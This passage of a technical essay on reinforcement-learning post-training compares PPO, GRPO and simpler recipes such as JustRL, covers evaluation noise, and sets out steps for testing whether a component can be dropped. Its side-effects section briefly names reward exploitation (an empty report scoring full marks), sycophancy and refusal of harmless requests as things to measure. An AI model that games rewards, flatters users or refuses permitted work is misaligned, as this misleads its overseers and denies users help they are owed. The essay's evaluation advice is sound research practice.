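| LIMA | Researchers' choice of sources and style | 1,000 selected or human-written examples, no comparisons | Crowdworkers, then GPT-4 |
| *Self-Rewarding Language Models* | Researchers' five-point grading scale | The model, after human examples | GPT-4, with a smaller human comparison |

People set the goals and checked at least some of the results in every row. Only the labels column shows where human involvement was actually removed, and even there the AI judges had learned from human data. Bai and colleagues expected that a lab could train a helpful model without human feedback too, using only a pretrained model and extensive prompting, but they did not try it.

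AI labels have probably replaced most routine human annotation permanently. They cost far less, and in Google's tests they worked about as well as human labels. DeepSeek's recipes for R1 and V4 rely heavily on them. No lab has publicly announced a return to mass labeling by crowdworkers after giving it up.

The evidence from the labor market is more mixed, and some routine labeling clearly continues. One contractor in *You Could Be Next* moved from writing criteria to rating ordinary chatbot conversations for tone and instruction-following, which is close to what InstructGPT's labelers did. Fortune reports that Mercor's listings start at $10 an hour for bilingual work. Closed labs don't publish how much routine labeling they buy.

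Changed conditions explain the growth of expert work better than regret over removing human labels does. Labs now train models for law, medicine and finance, where neither a crowdworker nor an automatic check can reliably recognize a good answer. Conditions may change again. According to Zhidongxi, some researchers expect simulated software environments to replace part of this human feedback, and in July 2026 Mercor announced that it was buying a company that designs them.

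## Weak comparisons, cost and publication incentives

In two of the five explanations, the cause lies outside the algorithms. Researchers may have relied on comparisons too weak to show whether a component was needed, or labs may have dropped and restored components because of cost and publication incentives. The evidence is strong for weak comparisons and good for cost in the case of some components, but most of the argument about publication incentives is conjecture.

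### Hidden changes in PPO

PPO began as a simplification of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), replacing its explicit constraint with a clip. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) found that the clip was not the main reason for PPO's higher scores. The standard PPO implementation also contained nine changes that the original PPO paper barely described or left out, and that the TRPO implementations lacked. For example, it rescaled rewards, lowered the learning rate during training and limited how far the value function's predictions could move in one update.

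The team lacked the compute to test every combination of all nine changes, so it switched four of them on and off in all 16 combinations, using two simulated walking robots. For each combination, it searched for the best learning rate and trained with five random seeds. PPO needed three of the four (reward scaling, the learning-rate schedule and a particular way of setting the starting weights) to reach its best scores. The team then ran PPO and TRPO with and without the extra changes, training at least 80 agents for each estimate. The changes affected performance more than the choice of algorithm did.

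Suppose the old algorithm scores 50, the new one scores 51, and a set of programming details adds 8 points to either. A researcher who uses those details only with the new algorithm will report a 9-point lead, but only 1 of those points comes from the algorithm.

The clip also let probability ratios regularly exceed its limits, Engstrom and colleagues found, because it doesn't bound the size of the step that crosses them. Even so, they found that the policy as a whole stayed close to its previous version.

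Comparisons between PPO and GRPO have the same weakness. For example, Z.ai's SAO beat standard GRPO on AIME 2025 mostly because of its filter for outdated tokens, which also works with GRPO. Methods called PPO can also behave differently from one another. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that plain PPO with λ = 1, rule-based rewards and no KL penalty was enough for a base model's scores to keep rising as training continued. Qi and colleagues saw standard PPO collapse at the same λ, with a different model and dataset.

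Hu and colleagues called their recipe minimalist although it kept the value function, which many other simple recipes remove. A recipe's simplicity therefore depends on which parts its developers count.

### The size of the measurement error

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much a finished model's score can change without further training. They tested models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on common mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the largest differences they found.

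| What changed | Largest difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random seed used to sample responses | 15 |
| Temperature, which sets how random the sampling is | 15 |
| Top-p, which restricts sampling to the likeliest tokens | 8 |
| Type of computer | 8 |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 |

The small size of tests such as AIME explains much of this.

DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on R1's responses, averaged 28.7 percent on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across ten runs. If two equally good models both vary this much, the gap between single runs has a standard deviation of about 6.8 points, so chance could easily produce a five-point lead. Averaging ten runs of each model reduces the gap's standard deviation to 2.1 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests of this size.

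Researchers who try several versions of their method and report the best one turn random noise into an apparent gain, whether the method removes components or restores them. If they run five equally good versions once each, with the same standard deviation of 4.8 points, the best score will on average be 5.6 points too high.

The team re-tested published models under one standard setup, running each model ten times on each AIME test. The table gives the average and standard deviation for some of these models. The first row in each group is the starting model, and the other rows are models that researchers trained from it with reinforcement learning.

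| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model** | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 |
| LIMR | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent on several benchmarks, but the re-test found no significant improvement. DeepScaleR gained 8.3 points on AIME 2024, about three times the standard error, and also improved on the 2025 problems. LIMR gained ten points on the 2024 problems but none on the 2025 ones, so more runs on the 2024 test would only have made a misleading result look more certain.

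These re-tests measured whether reinforcement learning helped at all, not whether a particular component did, but much of the evidence about value functions comes from the same tests. VAPO's lead over DAPO is fairly secure because its repeated training runs agreed closely. SAO's smaller lead over GRPO with the same filter has no repeated training runs to support it. Sampling more responses from one finished model cannot show how much the results would change if the model were trained again.

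Negative results deserve the same caution. In April 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that most reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's distilled model had produced no meaningful improvement, and that reliable recipes were still lacking. Later that year, *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) raised the same model's score on AIME 2024 from 29.9 to 52.6 percent, which showed that the earlier recipes had fallen far short of the model's limit.

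### JustRL's fixed recipe

During 2025, recipes for training small reasoning models accumulated techniques for keeping training stable. The JustRL paper lists nine, including resetting the reference model, penalizing long responses and changing length limits in stages. The second version of Nvidia's ProRL used six, while JustRL used one, the higher clipping limit from DAPO.

The rest of the recipe was standard GRPO with eight responses per prompt, a simple answer check, no KL penalty and a 16,000-token limit. The team trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models, using the same settings for both from start to finish. Each run took about 15 days on 32 processors. For each starting model, the table compares the results with the strongest rival recipe that had scores on all nine mathematics benchmarks.

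| Starting model | Rival recipe | Rival's average | JustRL's average | JustRL's estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled model | ProRL-V2 | 53.08 | 54.87 | About half the rival's |
| OpenMath-Nemotron | QuestA, which adds partial solutions as hints | 63.81 | 64.32 | About 40 percent of the rival's |

JustRL led its rivals by 1.8 and 0.5 points, with one reported training run per model, so it is safer to conclude that it matched them than that it beat them. The compute figures are also rough. The team counted every response at the maximum length, although JustRL's responses soon settled at 4,000 to 5,000 tokens, and assumed that the rivals discarded half their rollouts. Without that second assumption, the team still estimates that JustRL used no more compute than its rivals.

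JustRL is evidence that several additions are unnecessary, including ProRL's KL penalty and resets. It does not test whether a value function is needed, because neither it nor ProRL used one.

JustRL also tested adding two common techniques to its recipe. With a penalty for very long responses, accuracy on AIME 2024 leveled off at 50 percent, compared with 55 percent for the plain recipe. Adding a more lenient answer checker as well lowered it to 45 percent. The penalty had helped in DAPO, where it came from, but in JustRL it made the policy's responses much less varied, which probably ended exploration too early.

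These differences appeared only after about 2,000 steps. DeepScaleR's whole training run lasted 1,750 steps, and a test of that length would have shown little difference between the three versions. The result of a comparison can therefore depend on how much compute the researchers have.

The two tests show that an addition can do harm, but not which of the techniques JustRL left out were unnecessary. Limited compute ruled out those comparisons, and JustRL states that it can't isolate why its recipe worked. It advises starting with a simple recipe and adding to it only when it demonstrably fails.

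### JustRL II and the value function

The simple recipe did fail when its users allowed much longer responses. In *JustRL II* (2026), the MiniCPM RL Team applied it to a model with about 2 billion parameters and raised the response limit to 128,000 tokens. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from about 61 to 74 percent in the first 150 steps, then did not improve over the next 250. Meanwhile, the average response grew from about 30,000 tokens to as many as 50,000. The share of responses that hit the limit rose from 1 percent to between 6 and 8 percent, and more responses repeated themselves.

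In 55 to 70 percent of groups, all eight responses received the same reward, so the team discarded those groups. At those rates, the team had to sample an average of 2.2 to 3.3 groups to get one it could use.

The team blamed unsuitable training data and GRPO's practice of giving every token in a response the same credit. OpenBMB's *JustRL-II-base-model*, a page for the starting model, lists the changes:

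1. The team cut the training set from about 100,000 problems to 32,412. It removed unsolvable problems, rechecked answers with stronger models and dropped problems that the model already solved eight times out of eight.
2. It added a value function, which started from the policy's weights. Its first predictions matched the average success rate, so if the policy solved 40 percent of the problems, they would be about 0.4. As in VAPO, λ depended on response length.
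3. It added a control on excessive length that applied only to the end of a response.

The full recipe reached 81 percent by step 334. It still sampled eight responses per prompt and discarded groups with equal rewards, so the value function did not eliminate this waste. Dropping problems that the model always solved is more likely to have reduced it.

The value function may have produced only part of the seven-point gain. According to a figure caption, the GRPO baseline and the full recipe used the same data, but the description of the baseline lists the original 100,000 problems. Even if the data were the same, the full recipe also included the new length control, so the headline comparison cannot isolate the value function's effect. OpenBMB released the starting model so that others can repeat the recipe and its ablations, in which the team removed parts of the recipe one at a time.

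JustRL and JustRL II are connected as projects but have no known researchers in common, so JustRL II may not be a case of researchers reversing their own claim. JustRL has twelve authors, most of them at Tsinghua University. OpenBMB names three people for JustRL II, along with unnamed others, and none of the three worked on JustRL. THUNLP's *JustRL* (2025), the Tsinghua group's code page, notes that the developers of MiniCPM5-1B adopted the simple recipe in May 2026. They used the version with a value function for the next model in the series, MiniCPM5-2B.

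According to OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-2B*, the value function made training much more stable. OpenBMB used the method to train specialists, then merged 16 of them through on-policy distillation. The two stages together raised average scores by 11.0 points on reasoning and general tasks and by 7.0 on agent tasks. These figures don't separate the effect of the value function from that of the distillation.

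*Limite 1B* (2026) trained another small model, using group averages in the first two reinforcement learning runs and a value function in the third. The third run allowed responses of nearly 127,000 tokens, and the model improved substantially within 59 policy updates. That run also started from a better model, produced by further supervised training and averaging several checkpoints. The paper credits the improvement to the value function and the better starting model together.

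JustRL's original result is consistent with these later ones because it concerned mathematics with a 16,000-token limit. The MiniCPM team changed the recipe after it stopped working under new conditions, which supports the explanation that conditions changed more than the claim that the earlier evidence was wrong. Exactly how much the value function contributed in either later project remains uncertain.

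### Memory, time and engineering

Labs that drop the value function save memory, but they may save little time. Liu and colleagues measured both for Asymmetric PPO, which replaces one value function as large as the policy with two small ones. It used about 20 percent less peak memory than standard PPO and shortened each training step of around 800 seconds by about 20 seconds, or 2.5 percent. Its memory use and speed were close to those of GRPO, which has no value function.

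Two value functions of 1.7 billion parameters each were enough for a 14-billion-parameter policy. By the byte counts used earlier, together they need about 54 gigabytes during training, compared with 224 for a value function as large as the policy. One small value function could not guide the policy, and adding a second trained on the same data helped little because both made nearly the same predictions. Liu and colleagues therefore trained each on a different half of the responses to every prompt. With two 4-billion-parameter value functions, the method beat GRPO by about three points on average over four benchmarks.

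This result weakens the cost argument for removing value functions, since a lab can keep much of the saving by making them smaller. But the evidence has some of the same flaws as the evidence for removal. The published settings for the smaller policies list one random seed, and Liu and colleagues plan to use more. They also report an average of 61.3 for their method and 54.8 for VAPO, but they ran VAPO with its default settings, which ByteDance had chosen for a larger model. Their method did beat standard PPO in two model families, by 2.7 points with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 4.6 with a Llama model of the same size.

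At JustRL's scale, memory was a minor concern. In slides for a talk about the project, He (2026) presents removing the value function, the reference model and the reward model as successive savings. If each were as large as the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the three would need about 30 gigabytes, while the team's 32 processors had 2,560 gigabytes in total. Even without these components, a training step took about five minutes.

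Engineering effort is harder to measure, but Meta said it kept Llama 3's training loop simple for stability and ease of scaling, which are largely engineering concerns. Those reasons could justify using DPO even if it didn't produce a better model in a controlled comparison. Meta restored online reinforcement learning for Llama 4, when it also had much more efficient training software. The timing fits the explanation that engineering effort had kept the earlier loop simple, but Meta also wanted better reasoning, so easier engineering was probably not the only reason for the change.

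### Waiting for slow rollouts

As responses grew longer, the time spent generating them came to matter more than the computation added by a value function. When a system waits for a whole batch to finish, a few very long responses can leave most of its processors idle. *UloRL* (2025) reduced this delay by generating long responses in short segments, which made training 2.06 times as fast on a 30-billion-parameter model. The models and systems differed, but this gain is far larger than the 2.5 percent that Asymmetric PPO saved by shrinking the value function.

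Agent tasks add costs beyond the processors that run the model. Wei and colleagues mention isolated computers for running commands, calls to tools and outside services, and language-model judges. As each rollout becomes more expensive, it becomes easier to justify an extra network that helps the model learn more from it. Z.ai's return to a value function for GLM-5.2 fits this account, since the lab no longer had to wait for all the attempts in a group to finish.

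However, slow rollouts don't force a lab to restore the value function. Segmented generation changes how a system produces responses, so a lab could in principle combine it with group averages. K2-Horizon's developers, for example, kept group averages on long agent tasks. Costs can explain why a lab looked for a new method, but several methods may solve the same problem.

### Publication incentives

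Researchers may have reasons to publish both papers that remove components and papers that restore them. A method that works with fewer components is appealing, and once it is widely accepted, restoring one can also be presented as new. Both kinds of paper introduce a named method, whereas a careful test that finds no difference does not.

Some evidence fits this idea. Hochlehnert and colleagues warn that rapid publication and races for benchmark scores encourage methodological shortcuts. The talk on JustRL ends with the remark that the work's novelty may lie "in the absence of novelty", which suggests that the team expected readers to look for some. The machine learning conference ICLR accepted JustRL for its blog post track and Asymmetric PPO as a conference paper, but the two differ in much more than simplicity, so this does not show that reviewers prefer added components.

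Asymmetric PPO, which restores the value function, shares six of its ten authors with an earlier study that found training worked well without one, given just two added techniques. Their publications don't show whether these six researchers were looking for something new to publish or pursuing two reasonable ideas in turn.

The claim that publication incentives caused components to disappear and return is therefore conjecture. Better evidence would come from comparing how reviewers treated papers with equally strong experiments but opposite conclusions, or from records of experiments that researchers never published.

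Little evidence supports a related conjecture, that academic budgets favor removal because a smaller pipeline is cheaper to run. DeepSeek, a company with large computing resources, introduced GRPO and still trains without a value function. Asymmetric PPO, a project involving several universities and Alibaba, restored the value function with what the paper describes as limited GPU resources. The developers of MiniCPM5-2B and Limite 1B restored it for small models, where it needs the least extra memory.

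The effect of limited budgets on how thoroughly researchers test their claims is better documented. According to the slides, testing one technique takes two weeks on 32 GPUs, or about 10,750 GPU-hours. Testing ten techniques once each, without combinations, would take more than 107,000 GPU-hours. The slides also mention a scaling study that used over 400,000. Liu and colleagues limited responses to about 8,000 tokens, which they describe as a common academic setting. In JustRL II, the problems with group averages appeared when responses averaged 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, so a study with the usual academic limit could not have found them.

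## How to test a claim that a component can go

A published simplicity claim rests on particular tasks, models and budgets, and a practitioner's own will usually differ. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide based on training a 3-billion-parameter model, offers a standard for adopting any change. Tests should show that the change improves the abilities the team cares about, or that it brings a practical benefit, such as lower memory use, without hurting performance beyond the team's "acceptable limits". Removing a component usually has to meet the second condition, so the team must first decide how much loss it would accept. It can then follow these steps:

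| Step | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim's scope | Applying a result from short answers to long agent tasks |
| 2. List the component's jobs and find what does each one after removal | Overlooking a substitute, or a job that nothing does any more |
| 3. Tune both versions equally | Crediting the removal with gains that came from better settings |
| 4. Match total cost, including rollouts | Saving memory but spending more on generation |
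| 5. Vary the condition most likely to reverse the result | Treating a tie at one setting as a general rule |
| 6. Add the component back alone | Crediting one component with the effect of several changes |
| 7. Measure side effects as well as accuracy | Missing drift, exploited rewards, sycophancy or changes in refusals |
| 8. Decide in advance what would justify restoring the component | Explaining away bad results afterward |

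### Scope and jobs

A testable claim specifies the task, response length, model, batch size and acceptable loss. For example, "a 4-billion-parameter terminal agent, limited to 65,536 tokens and trained on 512 rollouts per update, loses at most two points without a value function" is testable. "GRPO works as well as PPO" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify any conditions under which it would be false.

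The team should then turn off the component's jobs one at a time. For a value function, setting λ to 1 removes bootstrapping but keeps the baseline. When Wei and colleagues did this in their control tasks, scores on a 0-to-1 scale stayed within 0.004 of those with light bootstrapping. A team with similar results would need a substitute for the baseline but not for bootstrapping.

If nothing in the simplified method does the removed component's job, that gap is a likely source of trouble. Ordinary DPO, for example, has nothing that scores responses outside its dataset, so a team that adopts it should check the quality of newly sampled responses during training.

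### Equal tuning

Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* distinguishes the setting under test from "nuisance" settings, which researchers must tune separately for each version to make the comparison fair. The learning rate is usually a nuisance setting, because its best value depends on the rest of the recipe. Researchers can hold other settings fixed to save compute, but their conclusion may then apply only to those values.

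Two versions that share the same settings may not be equally well tuned. Pan and colleagues tuned settings for each task but used the same ones for every method on that task. If PPO works best at half of GRPO's learning rate, a shared rate puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. Wei and colleagues tried four combinations of settings for the value function and used gradient measurements to check that GRPO's group size was close to the best. But both methods used a policy learning rate from earlier work, so the experiment doesn't show how either would perform at its best rate.

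The full version also has more settings to tune. If the simple version has two settings with three values each, it has nine combinations. If the value function adds two more such settings, the full version has 81, so a dozen trials would cover it much less thoroughly. The team can plot each version's best score against the number of trials. If the full version is still improving when the budget runs out, the comparison is unfinished. Google also advises widening the range of values tried if the best one lies at its edge.

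### How small a loss the test can detect

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a benchmark score into two parts. Here n is the number of problems and K is the number of responses per problem:

variance = (variance of success rates across problems + average sampling variance / K) / n

Suppose a model answers each of 30 problems once and solves half of them. The standard error is √(0.25 / 30), or about 9 points. With 32 responses per problem, the sampling noise falls to at most √(0.25 / 960), or 1.6 points. But a different 30 problems might have been easier or harder. If the model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the choice of problems contributes 5.3 points, and the total standard error is 5.4 points. With one response to each of 960 different problems, the total would be 1.6 points.

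Both versions should answer the same problems, so that an unusually hard set lowers both scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much this helps on HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. If researchers compare two overall scores, each based on one response per problem, the gap must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and averaging over many responses to each problem as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

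The next table uses Miller's formula to estimate the smallest gap that a test would detect four times out of five. It assumes evenly spread success rates, a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and a correlation of 0.9 between the two versions' success rates on individual problems.

| Problems | Responses per problem | Smallest detectable gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 |
| 30 | 32 | 8.4 |
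| 500 | 1 | 7.4 |
| 500 | 8 | 3.0 |

Averaging over neighboring checkpoints reduces sampling noise and takes little extra compute. In one of Wang's examples, two training runs differed by 1.7 standard errors on SWE-Bench Verified. After averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints, they differed by 3.5 standard errors.

However, more testing does not reduce the variation between training runs. On one question-answering test, Wang found that models trained with different random seeds differed significantly more often than chance would predict. A team should therefore train each version several times, or at least state that it compared only two finished models.

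The team should calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for the drop in performance when a component is removed, and accept the removal only if the whole interval is below the largest drop it will accept. A difference that isn't statistically significant does not show that the component is unnecessary, since a noisy test will miss all but large drops.

### When a value function pays for itself

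A fair comparison gives both versions the same total budget. Suppose that for each rollout, generation costs 80 units, updating the policy costs 20, and training a value function would cost another 20. The total is 100 without the value function and 120 with it. If the value function lets the team reach the same result with a fraction f of the rollouts, it pays only if:

120 × f < 100

So f must be below 5/6, which means that the value function must cut the rollouts needed by more than one sixth. The threshold depends on what the team counts:

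- If the computers on which an agent runs its commands add 40 units per rollout, the totals are 140 and 160, and the value function needs to save only one eighth.
- If pretraining the value function adds a fixed cost equal to 5 percent of the simple version's budget, the required saving rises to about 21 percent.
- If the two training costs stay the same however many rollouts the team uses, only generation gets cheaper. The condition becomes 80 × f + 40 < 100, so the value function must save more than a quarter.

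The team can estimate f with a small pilot. They train both versions at several batch sizes and find how many rollouts each needs to reach the same score.

### Conditions that could reverse the result

A team can choose which condition to vary by looking at what the component does. A value function reduces noise, so the most informative tests vary the response length and the number of rollouts per update. For a KL penalty, the team could compare a learned reward with an exact check, or a short run with a long one. For the supervised stage, it could start from base models with different success rates. Testing two widely separated settings is more useful than testing several similar ones.

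The team should also add the component back to the simple version without changing anything else. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026), which describes an automated search over complete recipes, warns that comparing recipes that differ in several ways does not isolate the effect of any one component.

The loss from removing a component from the full recipe doesn't measure what that component would add to a simple one. *UniSD* (2026) removed five components of a self-training recipe one at a time and measured accuracy on science questions. The full recipe scored 85.0 percent, and the removals lowered that score by 3.5, 2.5, 1.4, 1.0 and 0.2 points. These losses add up to 8.6 points, but the full recipe beat the original model by only 3.5, so the components evidently depend on one another.

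The order in which components are added matters for the same reason. He et al. added a more lenient answer checker to JustRL only after adding a length penalty, and accuracy dropped further. They did not test the checker alone, so this further drop might not have occurred without the penalty.

### Side effects

Accuracy can hold steady while other behavior gets worse. A team should compare both versions on at least these measures:

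- Drift: scores on tasks outside the training data, and the KL divergence from the starting model.
- Exploited rewards: the quality of high-scoring responses according to people or a grader that training did not use. Submitting an empty answer to every automatic check can also expose faults before training begins. Wei and colleagues excluded one terminal task because missing input files let an empty report earn full marks.
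- Sycophancy: how often the model changes a correct answer when the user states a wrong belief.
- Refusals: how often the model refuses harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones that resemble them. A model that refuses everything would look perfect on the harmful requests alone.

Small tests need care when failures are rare. If a model complies with none of 100 harmful requests, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, including the Wilson interval for proportions. Here, the 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.7 percent, so the true compliance rate could still be a few percent.

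Tracking training signals other than the reward also helps. *LLMZero* (2026) describes a language model that adjusts reinforcement learning settings. When it received only the reward, without signals such as KL divergence, entropy and response length, the average test score of the models it trained fell from 61.5 to 49.5 percent. The experiment tested an automated tuner, but a person who watches only the reward lacks the same information.

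### A rule for restoring a component

Before training, the team should choose a sign that the removed component's job has become important, and set a threshold for it. If the sign passes the threshold, the team continues training from the same checkpoint in two runs, one with only that component added back and one without it. The team keeps the component if, for the same total budget, the gain exceeds both the noise and the loss the team had agreed to accept, or if the component brings a side effect back within its limit.

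The thresholds below are examples, and a team should set its own from a pilot run.

| Removed component | Sign to watch | Example threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | Progress on long tasks | No gain for 200 steps while responses get longer |
| Reward model, when using DPO | Quality of newly sampled responses | A decline at two checkpoints in a row while DPO's loss improves |
| KL penalty | Scores outside the training data | A drop of more than two points |
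| Supervised stage | Prompts with at least one successful rollout | Fewer than one in ten |
| Human comparisons | The AI judge's agreement with people | A drop of more than six points between random samples of 400 labels |

The comparison is necessary because the same sign can have several causes. Progress on long tasks may stop because the method lacks a value function, but it may also stop because the training problems are too easy or have wrong answers, which a value function can't fix.

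Pan and colleagues set a threshold in their published method, which uses the value function only when its explained variance is above zero. A team that has removed its value function can't calculate explained variance directly, but it could train a value function on saved rollouts without letting it influence the policy, then check whether it predicts rewards on new prompts better than a group average does.

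### A claim that held

JustRL (He et al.) is evidence that small reasoning models don't need most of the stabilizing techniques in other recipes. It limits this claim to mathematics and models with 1.5 billion parameters. It also checks whether training still works without the techniques. Entropy, which measures how varied the policy's choices are, stayed between 1.0 and 1.6 late in training, but adding a length penalty reduced it to between 0.5 and 0.6. JustRL uses the same settings for both starting models, so extra tuning is unlikely to explain the good results.

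The comparison between JustRL and BroRL has to account for total compute. BroRL, which samples 512 responses per prompt, scored 57.5 percent on AIME 2024 to JustRL's 52.6, but it used about five times as much compute. Its higher score therefore does not refute the claim that a simple recipe can match complex ones with similar or less compute. On AIME 2025, JustRL scored higher, 38.8 percent to 36.9.

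Other steps expose gaps in the evidence for JustRL. It led ProRL-V2 on AIME 2024 by 0.7 points, which is within the sampling noise of a 30-problem test. Its average over nine benchmarks gives those 30 problems as much weight as the 500 in MATH-500. The experiments did not measure abilities outside mathematics or vary the limit on response length. When another team later allowed much longer responses, the recipe stalled. The claim held within its stated scope, so a team training a small mathematics model with a similar limit has good reason to start with JustRL.

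### A claim that reversed

The claim that language models don't need a value function had good support on short responses, but it failed on terminal tasks with small batches. In Wei and colleagues' experiments with 128 rollouts per update, GRPO scored 4.7 points below PPO with moderate bootstrapping. The 95 percent interval for that gap, calculated from the published standard errors, is 2.5 to 6.9 points, so a team that will accept a drop of at most two points should keep the value function.

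With 2,048 rollouts, GRPO scored 0.2 points lower, with an interval from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 1.9. A team that would accept a three-point loss could drop the value function at this batch size, but a team with a one-point limit would need more evidence. The uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests in both cases, because each score comes from a single training run. The published results also cover only task success, so either team would still need to compare side effects.

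### When a small team should accept a loss

A small team can reasonably choose a method it knows is slightly worse if it can put the compute it saves to better use. Suppose a run takes 100 GPU-hours with the simple method and 250 with the full one, which scores one point higher. Then 1,000 GPU-hours is enough for ten simple runs or four full ones. If the team tries a different data mixture in each run, and the mixtures' true effects vary with a standard deviation of three points, the best of ten will on average be 4.6 points above the mean and the best of four 3.1 points above it. Assuming the team can identify the best mixture, the extra runs gain 1.5 points, which more than makes up for the one point lost by using the simple method.

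Data can matter this much in practice, as Ivison and colleagues' comparison of PPO and DPO showed.

The simpler method also makes sense if the team lacks the time or expertise to get the full one working well, since a badly trained value function can be worse than none. Google advises adopting a change only on strong evidence, to avoid needless complexity in the pipeline. The team should keep its checkpoints and data so it can restore the component later.

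A gain in accuracy or a lower cost should not make up for a loss in safety that exceeds the team's limit. The method with fewer components is also not always cheaper. Small teams often have to use small batches, and a value function saves the most rollouts when batches are small and agent tasks are long.
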